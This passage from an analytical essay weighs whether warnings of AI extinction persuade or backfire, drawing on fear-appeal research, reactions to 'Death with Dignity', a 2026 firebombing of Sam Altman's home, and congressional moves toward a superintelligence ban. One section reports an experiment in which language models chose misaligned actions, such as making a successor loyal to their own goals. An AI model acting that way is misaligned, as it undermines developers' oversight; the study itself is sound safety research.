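| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | None found |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 246 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 |

All three found that efficacy helps, but they disagree about what fear does without it. This may be partly because people sometimes already know what to do when a message gives no advice. Smokers know that quitting would protect them, so a message that only frightens them can still work. Few people know what would protect them from superintelligence, so a warning of AI doom that says nothing about solutions may do worse than the 0.21 and 0.18 in the table.

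Researchers also disagree about which part of efficacy matters. In *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014) reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that self-efficacy was especially important, and that health campaigns should consider methods other than fear. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people they could take the action made no difference to the effect, which was 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without one. Only one of the 84 manuscripts they examined had varied self-efficacy separately, so the question is still open.

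In that experiment, published in 1987, Wurtele and Maddux warned women about the dangers of not exercising. The warning had an effect of 1.42 on women who received no efficacy message, −0.11 on those who heard only that they could exercise, 0.75 on those who heard only that exercise works, and 1.22 on those who heard both. No theory predicts that pattern, and much of the variation is probably due to chance, since each figure comes from only 40 women.

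A larger anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella fits the theory much better. Their threatening message had no effect on the intentions of people who received a weak efficacy message (−0.01, 277 people), but a large effect on those who received a strong one (0.81, 278 people).

### Whether stronger fear backfires

In the 1950s some psychologists proposed that fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point, after which people start to avoid the message. If they were right, a forecast of near-certain extinction might persuade fewer people than a milder one.

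Across experiments that compared at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that highly frightening messages did about as well, on average, as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). They concluded that extra fear eventually stops helping but does no harm, and that nobody had identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The comparison used only 21 samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24. High fear could therefore cancel out the average benefit of a fear appeal, or nearly double it. Studies that track changes in each person's fear, instead of comparing different people, have also found that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls as fear increases further.

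By 2018 researchers on both sides of this dispute agreed that threats have at best a small effect on people who doubt they can do anything about the danger, unless something strengthens their belief that they can. They still disagreed about whether the effect is weak or harmful.

MIRI's leaders frighten alignment researchers and also tell them that the remedy doesn't work. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons that tested messages of this kind, with an average effect of 0.23, and 10 that tested frightening messages describing the action as difficult, with an average effect of 0.09. Neither average differed reliably from the results for messages that left the subject out. There are few such experiments, probably because researchers consider it unethical to frighten people and then discourage them from protecting themselves.

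Fear-appeal research offers one argument for announcing a high probability. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that messages stressing only how bad an outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while messages that also stressed people's personal risk changed all three. Extinction is already about as bad as an outcome can be, so a forecaster can add to the threat only by making it seem more likely or closer.

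But a 10% chance of everyone dying is frightening too. If that already frightens people as much as is useful, raising the forecast to 98% may add nothing. The experiments mostly changed how messages described a danger, rather than its stated probability, so they can't show whether a higher forecast has more effect.

### From smoking to extinction

There are good reasons not to apply these averages directly to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and nearly half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. The effect also depended on the subject. It was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, based on 11 comparisons. One person can benefit from a cancer test, but nobody can stop global warming or an AI race alone.

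Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages had a larger average effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than when they recommended doing something repeatedly (0.21). A warning about AI might therefore produce letters to politicians more easily than years of campaigning or research.

Frightening messages can fail to produce even a single action, such as getting vaccinated. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that these messages generally made people more willing to seek information, tell others and get vaccinated. Only one study checked whether people got the vaccine, and in that study adding a fear appeal made no difference.

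Two climate studies are closer to the AI case. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students articles about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. In a second experiment, the researchers encouraged some of 45 volunteers to think of the world as fair, then showed all of them a video about the dangers of global warming. Those encouraged to see the world as fair were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

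This looks like the denial the theory predicts, but the samples were small. In the first experiment, the gloomy article also left out the solutions that the hopeful one offered, so the students may have been reacting to the lack of solutions rather than to the gloom.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study, tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted. None of the messages made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

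This result is more favorable to MIRI than it may seem, because a treaty campaign needs many people to talk about the danger, and sharing a post takes almost no effort. But the campaign also needs some people to work hard for years, and gloom is less likely to motivate that.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of AI doom distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

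This is good evidence against the distraction complaint. It is weaker evidence on whether doom warnings make people act, because people can become more worried and still do nothing. The experiments also compared different kinds of risk, rather than a near-certain catastrophe with a less likely one.

Researchers could test MIRI's approach directly by randomly assigning people to read that superintelligence has either a 10% or a 98% chance of killing everyone if somebody builds it. Half of each group would also read how a treaty could prevent this. The researchers could then offer everyone the chance to write to a politician, and count the letters from each group.

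Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between two groups, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people in each. Finding out whether the treaty information helps more at 98% than at 10% takes twice as many people per group, because it means comparing two differences. With four groups of 3,140, the experiment would need over 12,500 people. That is feasible for an online survey, and cheap compared with basing an international campaign on a guess.

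### Reactions to "Death with Dignity"

Unlike the members of the public in these experiments, people who already work on AI safety know the threat well and have chosen a way to respond to it. Yudkowsky told them in a 2022 post that this response would almost certainly fail.

The post moved some readers to act. One wrote that the post and an alignment report whose proposals looked unworkable had convinced them that nobody knew what to do, and that this finally led them to try to solve alignment. Another described the same experience and said they had changed their life plans fairly radically.

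These reactions may be consistent with the theory, even though they seem to contradict it. Readers who thought experts had the problem under control had little reason to join in. Learning that the experts were stuck made an extra person seem more useful, at least to those with the skills to help.

Others found the post painful. One reader said it had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. This reader guessed that such thoughts badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI safety researchers, but admitted knowing little about the researchers' state of mind. Another said that trying to help humanity die with dignity would feel like giving up, and expected to fight less hard with that as the goal.

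In a comment on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish wrote that a leading alignment researcher had told him they were less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

A few readers responded with desperate ideas. One suggested that a researcher might work harder if a colleague controlled an electrode in the pleasure centre of the researcher's brain. Yudkowsky advised people tempted by drastic or unethical plans to step back, because such plans would almost certainly fail and would damage the reputation of everyone still doing useful work.

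All of this evidence is anecdotal. People who comment on a post are not a fair sample of its readers, and anyone who quietly left the field probably had little reason to write. The readers who promised to start research may not have kept at it. To measure the effect on morale, somebody would have to ask a representative group of researchers about their plans before and after they read such a message, and check later what they did.

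Climate activists have had a similar problem for longer. A member of the protest group Scientist Rebellion replied to the tearful reader that despair had left some activists suicidal and unable to act, and was now one of the main threats to the movement. The group responded with training and events to prevent burnout, and asked members what work they could keep doing for a decade. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need to be optimistic to stay active. If so, researchers might be able to accept a grim forecast without giving up, provided they have useful work and support from colleagues.

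### Playing to one's outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's aim of maximising the log odds of survival but wanted a less depressing way to think about it. He took one from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player.

Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two particular cards from the 40 left in the deck. The chance of that is 5%. The better player knows that defeat is likely, but assumes the right card will come and makes the move that would win if it did. A more cautious player might spend the turn limiting the damage and then lose anyway.

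Applied to AI, playing to one's outs might mean looking for alignment methods that could work, recruiting exceptionally able researchers or finding policies that buy time. Ladish thought any successful plan would need several things to go right. If there are three, each with an independent 30% chance, the plan has a chance of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

A researcher who raises one of these probabilities from 30% to 60% doubles the plan's chance of success from 2.7% to 5.4%, so the work is useful even though the plan will probably still fail.

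Ladish believed that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy and that only the feeling differed. "Playing" suggests effort, whereas "dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. In fear-appeal research terms, his version keeps the threat but gives people more reason to think their actions could help.

His readers pointed out that a card player knows which cards can win, while nobody knows what would save humanity, so a researcher might mistake a hopeless idea for an out or overlook better ones. Yudkowsky had already warned against planning around a lucky assumption. Another reader worried that a hundred people each pursuing their own out would get in one another's way.

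A more serious objection is that someone convinced that only a desperate action could save the world might take it. A plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves alignment, and the harm done by just a few such people might outweigh the good done by everyone else. Ladish thought this was a legitimate concern, though he added that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly.

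One commenter defended the original wording. If every plan appears to leave humanity with no chance, people can't choose between plans by comparing their chances of success, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. This works only if their sense of dignity is a good guide to what would help. Ladish's version seems better for people who need hope to keep working, though he said he didn't know how many others would respond to it as he did.

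### What MIRI asks people to do

The wording of a forecast can affect whether people believe they can prevent the outcome. An unconditional forecast of near-certain doom implies that efforts to prevent it will probably fail, whereas "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves room for them to succeed. The book's title therefore suits a fear appeal much better than "Death with Dignity" did, since it names the action to avoid.

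MIRI also gives reasons to think a halt would work. Its draft treaty explains how inspectors could find large groups of chips, and why it would help inspectors that a few companies control chip production. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were more effective when they included this kind of information.

It is harder to persuade people that they can help bring a treaty about. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called its efforts to secure a halt or an off switch "very unlikely to save us". A voter who accepts this may believe that a treaty would work but that campaigning for one is hopeless. Bigsby and Albarracín found no experiment that encouraged people to think an action would work while discouraging them from thinking they could do it, so their results don't show how such a voter would react.

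The contribution of one person also feels tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a million letters would raise the chance of a successful treaty from 5% to 15%. On average each letter adds one ten-millionth. If superintelligence would otherwise have a 95% chance of killing eight billion people, each letter saves an expected

0.0000001 × 0.95 × 8,000,000,000 = 760 lives

At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected number of lives saved is 80. Either number would be an excellent result for an hour's work, but few people feel moved by a one in ten million chance of making a difference. A campaign might do better to ask people for something whose effect they can see, such as persuading one local politician to take a public position.

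Some people combine extreme pessimism with a belief that they can help. A campaigner who turned 26 in 2026 wrote that this birthday might be their last, and that people had between six months and three years to convince everyone else of the danger. The campaigner had once ignored governments, believing they couldn't respond sensibly, but reconsidered after seeing that some officials would listen. This is one case, though it resembles Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2023.

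Alignment researchers get much less encouragement. MIRI's leaders tell them that alignment is probably too hard for humans at their current level of intelligence, and that a halt is needed first. A researcher who believes this could switch to campaigning for a treaty, but good researchers may be poor campaigners. Another could decide that MIRI is wrong, either because they have good arguments or only to feel better, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

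People who build frontier AI may be harder still to persuade, because MIRI is asking them to stop doing work they are proud of. Tannenbaum and colleagues separately analyzed messages that asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. The average effect was −0.11 when such messages mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. These figures come from only 18 and 6 samples, respectively, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, telling AI developers that their work will kill everyone may be a poor way to get them to stop.

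The leaders of the United States and China have more power to act on the warning than anyone else. Either could propose talks at any time, but a halt would require both to agree.

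## How doom warnings can hasten what they warn of

A leader who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone may decide that a rival must not get something so powerful first. OpenAI's founders reasoned roughly this way about Google. Doom warnings might also do harm by serving as free advertising for AI companies, becoming training text for AI systems, or being used to justify violence.

### Recruiting the builders

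Around 2010, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind. According to a *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, they went to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who took superhuman AI seriously. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor.

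Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million. According to Fortune (2023), Altman, Elon Musk and others responded the next year by founding OpenAI as a nonprofit, because they feared that Google's lead in AI could become a monopoly. They also feared AI itself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

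Yudkowsky's writing reached several of these people. In his *Book Review*, Hashim says that Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, read it avidly, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was an early follower of the movement Yudkowsky helped to start. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", citing his role in DeepMind's funding and in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so his claim isn't a careful estimate, but both examples have some basis.

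A warning about superintelligence contains two claims: that people could build something enormously powerful, and that it would be dangerous. Someone who believes the first claim but doubts the second has a reason to build it, and so does someone who believes both but trusts themselves more than their competitors.

The near-certain forecast can't have inspired DeepMind or OpenAI, because Yudkowsky only made it public years after their founders had started work. In 2010 his institute hoped that careful people could build a friendly superintelligence before careless people built a deadly one. That hope gave careful people a reason to join the race. The later warning that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gives them no such reason if they believe all of it. Amodei, who accepts a serious risk of catastrophe but not near-certain doom, has gone on building.

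It is hard to know what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was an unpopular bet, but he stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and mainstream for him, according to a second *Book Review* of Mallaby's history. So within about two years, AI no longer depended on investors with unusual tastes. Google also had its own AI researchers, who in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky's circle probably brought the race forward by a few years at most, and may have had more influence on who took part.

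Yudkowsky has since made an argument that would play down his own role. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. By the same reasoning, somebody else would have funded DeepMind or a company like it. But the argument is more convincing for 2026, when Nvidia couldn't meet demand for its chips, than for 2010, when few investors would listen to anyone talking about AGI.

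### Advertising and distraction

A company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Platformer points out that Altman and other AI chief executives have talked about AI in existential terms for a decade.

The computer scientist Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, calls doom scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts" in *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He argues that their writers collect the ambitions of engineers, executives and investors, which companies then spend trillions of dollars trying to achieve, so the writers shouldn't get much credit if the predictions come true. His account resembles Moore's law, a forecast that an industry adopted as its schedule.

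Recht also objects to the numbers. He argues that once experts turn a political question into a calculation, people without the right technical training lose their say, even if the decision will change their lives.

Recht's argument could explain why a scenario gets the pace of AI progress right. It explains much less about extinction, which no company is aiming for. Recht writes that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but he gives no example of anyone who wants AI to kill us all. He also accepts that the people issuing the warnings believe them.

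The charge that doom warnings are advertising for AI companies fits MIRI especially badly, because MIRI wants governments to ban those companies' main work.

The charge is more plausible for warnings from inside the industry. Williamson (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* that Coxon anticipated it when he resigned from Anthropic, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt". The fact that he gave up his shares is better evidence, because someone running a marketing stunt would also deny it.

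Even so, a sincere warning can be good publicity for AI companies. An investor may hear that AI will soon surpass humans at everything, disregard the prediction that it will kill everyone, and buy shares in those companies. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and doing so would be difficult because investors have many other reasons to expect AI to become powerful.

Other critics worry that warnings of doom draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such effect on the public, but politicians have less time than survey respondents and can pass only a few laws. In the LessWrong discussion of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one reader quotes a critic named Mock, who argues that the warnings distract policymakers and give companies an excuse to avoid regulation. If AI could kill everyone, the American and British governments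 won't want the Chinese Communist Party to develop it first, so companies can present any rule that slows them down as helping China.

That excuse shouldn't persuade a government that accepts MIRI's forecast, because under that forecast it doesn't matter which country builds superintelligence first. Here too, the warning does the most harm when people believe that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would be disastrous whoever built it.

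### Stories of hostile AI as training data

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about murderous machines and essays about why AI will kill everyone. A model acting as an AI assistant may draw on descriptions of AI behavior in that text. If so, warnings that AI will turn against people could make that a little more likely. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

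Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They varied only the text about AI:

- One model read ordinary web text.
- Another read web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the data.
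- The other two read ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. In one model's documents the AIs misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some scenarios came from articles and the rest from textbooks. The extra documents covered only the kind of situation found in the articles, so the researchers could use the textbook scenarios to test whether the documents also affected the models' choices in other situations.

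| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The stories of misbehaviour did little harm. They raised misaligned choices by six percentage points, to 51%, in the situations they described and had no effect in the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model still did not clearly favour misbehaviour. Some of the six-point rise may also be luck, because Tice and colleagues did only one full training run for each version, as each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time.

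The filtering result is more worrying, because it suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, from news reports to novels, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to forecasts of extinction, let alone to MIRI's small share of them.

Companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them. When Tice and colleagues did the same, the model trained on the extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that exposure to plenty of bad behaviour makes it easier to train a model out of it. But when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

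These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. They were much less capable than the ones companies were selling in 2026, and they couldn't carry out long plans. Frontier models also go through far more safety training. No one knows whether a model like GPT-6 Astra would be affected in the same way.

If the effect does carry over, developers would do better to add stories of AIs behaving well to the training data than to ask people to stop warning about AI. Adding such stories helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit lasted through safety training. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the stories lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.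 Many of the stories show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, so training on text about the danger may help a model as long as it is also trained on examples of an AI resisting it.

This result makes it hard to both accept MIRI's forecast and blame doom stories for AI's bad behaviour. If 1% of the training text can make an AI's goals good or bad, alignment is easier than MIRI believes. If the text changes only the character the AI plays, as MIRI would probably say, stories of hostile AI don't do much lasting harm.

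### Violence

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, police told Fortune (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Prosecutors accuse the man of both acts. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to California to kill Altman and was carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that it also discussed "our impending extinction".

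He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyer called the case "a property crime at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that she said in July he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment.

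Someone also fired a gun at Altman's home within three days of the first attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities linked the firebomb to hatred of AI, but does not report such a link for the gunfire.

Campaigners quickly condemned the firebombing. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI also condemned it in *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), and disclosed that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), both PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, said he had never been a member.

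If the allegations are true, fear of extinction seems to have influenced whom he attacked. It is much harder to say whether he would have become violent without it, since a person in a psychotic state can fixate on almost any frightening idea. Violence is a very rare response, since the Public First poll suggests tens of millions of American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. But a single attack can kill somebody, and more people hear these warnings every year.

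Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three days after the firebombing. He argues that private violence can't prevent superintelligence, because a ban works only if it applies everywhere. If one executive disappeared, the company would appoint another, and if one company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research, he says, would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

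One LessWrong reader thought the comparison would mean little to a would-be attacker, who probably believes that killing an executive gives humanity more time. Showing that violence would almost certainly fail isn't enough, because even a tiny chance of success can look worth taking when eight billion lives are at stake. The stronger practical argument is that violence makes a treaty less likely by turning the public and politicians against everyone who wants one.

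Yudkowsky also makes that argument, claiming that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, but the evidence is thinner than he suggests. A reader in the same discussion cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Nonviolent protest increased sympathy for the cause (d = 0.25), while violent protest had no clear effect (d = −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). So violence appears to lose the sympathy that peaceful protest gains, but these experiments don't show that it sets a cause back. They also measured sympathy, which may not lead to a change in the law.

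Another reader, who liked the essay, said that long arguments about whether terrorism works make some people uneasy, and that some took Yudkowsky to be implying that terrorism would be worth it if it did work. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said that, and linked to an older essay in which he argued that, for humans, ends don't justify means. Others in AI safety said outright that trying to murder Altman is evil. A moral rule is also safer than a calculation, because a frightened person can easily get the calculation wrong.

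Some of Yudkowsky's critics see no real difference between a firebomb and his proposal to enforce a ban by airstrike if necessary. He answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. A country would know the limit in advance, be warned if it crossed it, and be able to prevent the attack by switching off its computers, whereas people can't protect themselves from a firebomber by obeying a published rule.

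This difference is real, but it doesn't make the airstrikes safe. Yudkowsky would threaten a conventional strike even against North Korea, which he believes has around 50 nuclear bombs, and he relies on its leaders being too sensible to respond with a nuclear weapon. A reader also objected that states don't always use force predictably, and that people resisting a lawless government sometimes respect the law more than the government does.

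Yudkowsky has not always chosen his words carefully. In the 2023 Bankless interview, he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty to use nuclear weapons for enforcement. In a statement that a LessWrong reader quotes, he withdrew the example and apologised, saying he had been improvising and didn't endorse it as a policy.

After the attacks on his home, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" in a blog post that, Platformer noted, contained some existential language of its own. Softer language might help, and campaigners can avoid calling individual executives murderers. But people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone can't persuade governments to act on that belief while hiding it.

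Yudkowsky gives a small example of what persuasion can do. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. He wasn't sure he had caused the change, but was amazed that he might have.

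## What governments and AI companies did

By December 2026, no government had halted the development of superintelligence. Politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada had warned that it could cause human extinction, and two members of the US Congress had proposed a ban. But these politicians seldom cited Yudkowsky or Soares. The strictest action the US government took against an AI model in 2026 concerned hacking and foreign users.

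Politicians have mostly responded to warnings of AI doom by mentioning or endorsing them. Proposing a law in response takes more political effort, and getting it passed takes more still.

### Early attention in Congress

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended the 2023 Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking for everyone's p(doom). MIRI had not expected senators to be so interested. It thought they might still reject a halt, but hoped to lay the groundwork for one in case a serious AI disaster, short of extinction, later alarmed them. Three years later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that Congress had "done little to rein in the AI industry".

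Some members of Congress feared both rogue AI and China. At a House hearing in June 2025, three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He then moved straight on to China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him as saying that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". Although fear of rogue AI gives both countries a reason to stop, America also has a reason to hurry if it fears Chinese AI.

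In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, adding that AI companies weren't really focused on the problem it raises. The book may not have changed his mind, since he had already said in a 2007 speech that engineered intelligence was a potentially more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons.

The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". In his opening remarks (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026), Brian Mast argued that because AI helps to improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the same idea. Mast treated self-improving AI as a reason to win the race, whereas Yudkowsky sees an intelligence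 explosion as a danger to everyone.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, which Sherman's gesture inspired, used AI models to research and score the public statements of every member of Congress. It found no substantial statements about AI from 151 of them, and listed 21 who took AGI seriously. Seven of the 21 worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. Others feared the technology itself, including Ted Lieu, a computer science graduate who has said it could "destroy the world, literally". The tally is only a rough guide, because AI-generated scores are noisy and politicians don't always vote as they speak.

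### Signatures for a ban

The October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which Yoshua Bengio signed, drew support from opposite ends of American politics. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) lists among its supporters former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

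All three had left government, so none of them had to turn the statement into policy or defend it to voters. The security officials who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book had also left government. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Fiona Hill, formerly of the White House National Security Council, calling the book an "urgent plea for us to step back". Jack Shanahan, the retired general, doubts that AI's current course will lead to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

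More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban, according to a June 2026 article by Andrea Miotti in the magazine Persuasion. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban.

This count comes from a campaigner, and he mentions no law that resulted. "Up to a ban" could also include lawmakers who want something weaker. Still, these lawmakers were in office when they signed the warning, which was about extinction rather than jobs or data centres. ControlAI probably helped win their support, since it briefs lawmakers, as Miotti discusses in Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

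Like MIRI, Miotti argues that engineers grow AI systems they don't understand, that no technical solution is in sight, and that a ban would be enforceable because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. But he gives no probability of doom, and he cites Nobel laureates, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies on the risk of extinction. He suggests sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway, and doesn't mention MIRI's last resort of military strikes.

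### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has come closest to proposing what MIRI wants. He was worried before the book appeared, saying in July 2025 that very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI and that he had talked to one of them that day.

He explained his reasons at more length in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Most of the speech was about jobs, inequality, children and the environment. On the danger to humanity, he said Geoffrey Hinton and other experts had told him there was "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI". He also mentioned unnamed researchers he had met in California.

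MIRI is based in California, but the speech doesn't show whether its staff were among those researchers. The evidence of an indirect connection is better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sanders appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who had suggested "playing to your outs" as an alternative to Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity". Some of MIRI's thinking may have reached Sanders through people like Ladish.

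In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) justifies the proposal by quoting the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, a letter Yudkowsky had refused to sign.

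The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. This appears to be the rule Yudkowsky thought he might have prompted. If he did, it is a rare case of a MIRI leader affecting the text of a bill.

A moratorium on new data centres would not stop companies from training more powerful AI in the ones they already have. Its sponsors also wanted it for different reasons. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that Sanders spoke at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity prices. The article gave the bill virtually no chance of becoming law, and called AI safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Environmental and labour groups have more lobbyists and voters than AI safety groups, so a compromise might help with electricity prices but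 do little about superintelligence.

In April Sanders also tried to get American and Chinese scientists to discuss the danger publicly. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a panel at the Capitol that warned of an existential risk to humanity. The Chinese speakers joined online. According to Pekingnology, Fox News said he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and a Washington Post editorial called his ideas about cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Anyone who wants the United States and China to agree on a halt could face similar criticism.

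### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban and said he was siding with the "doomers".

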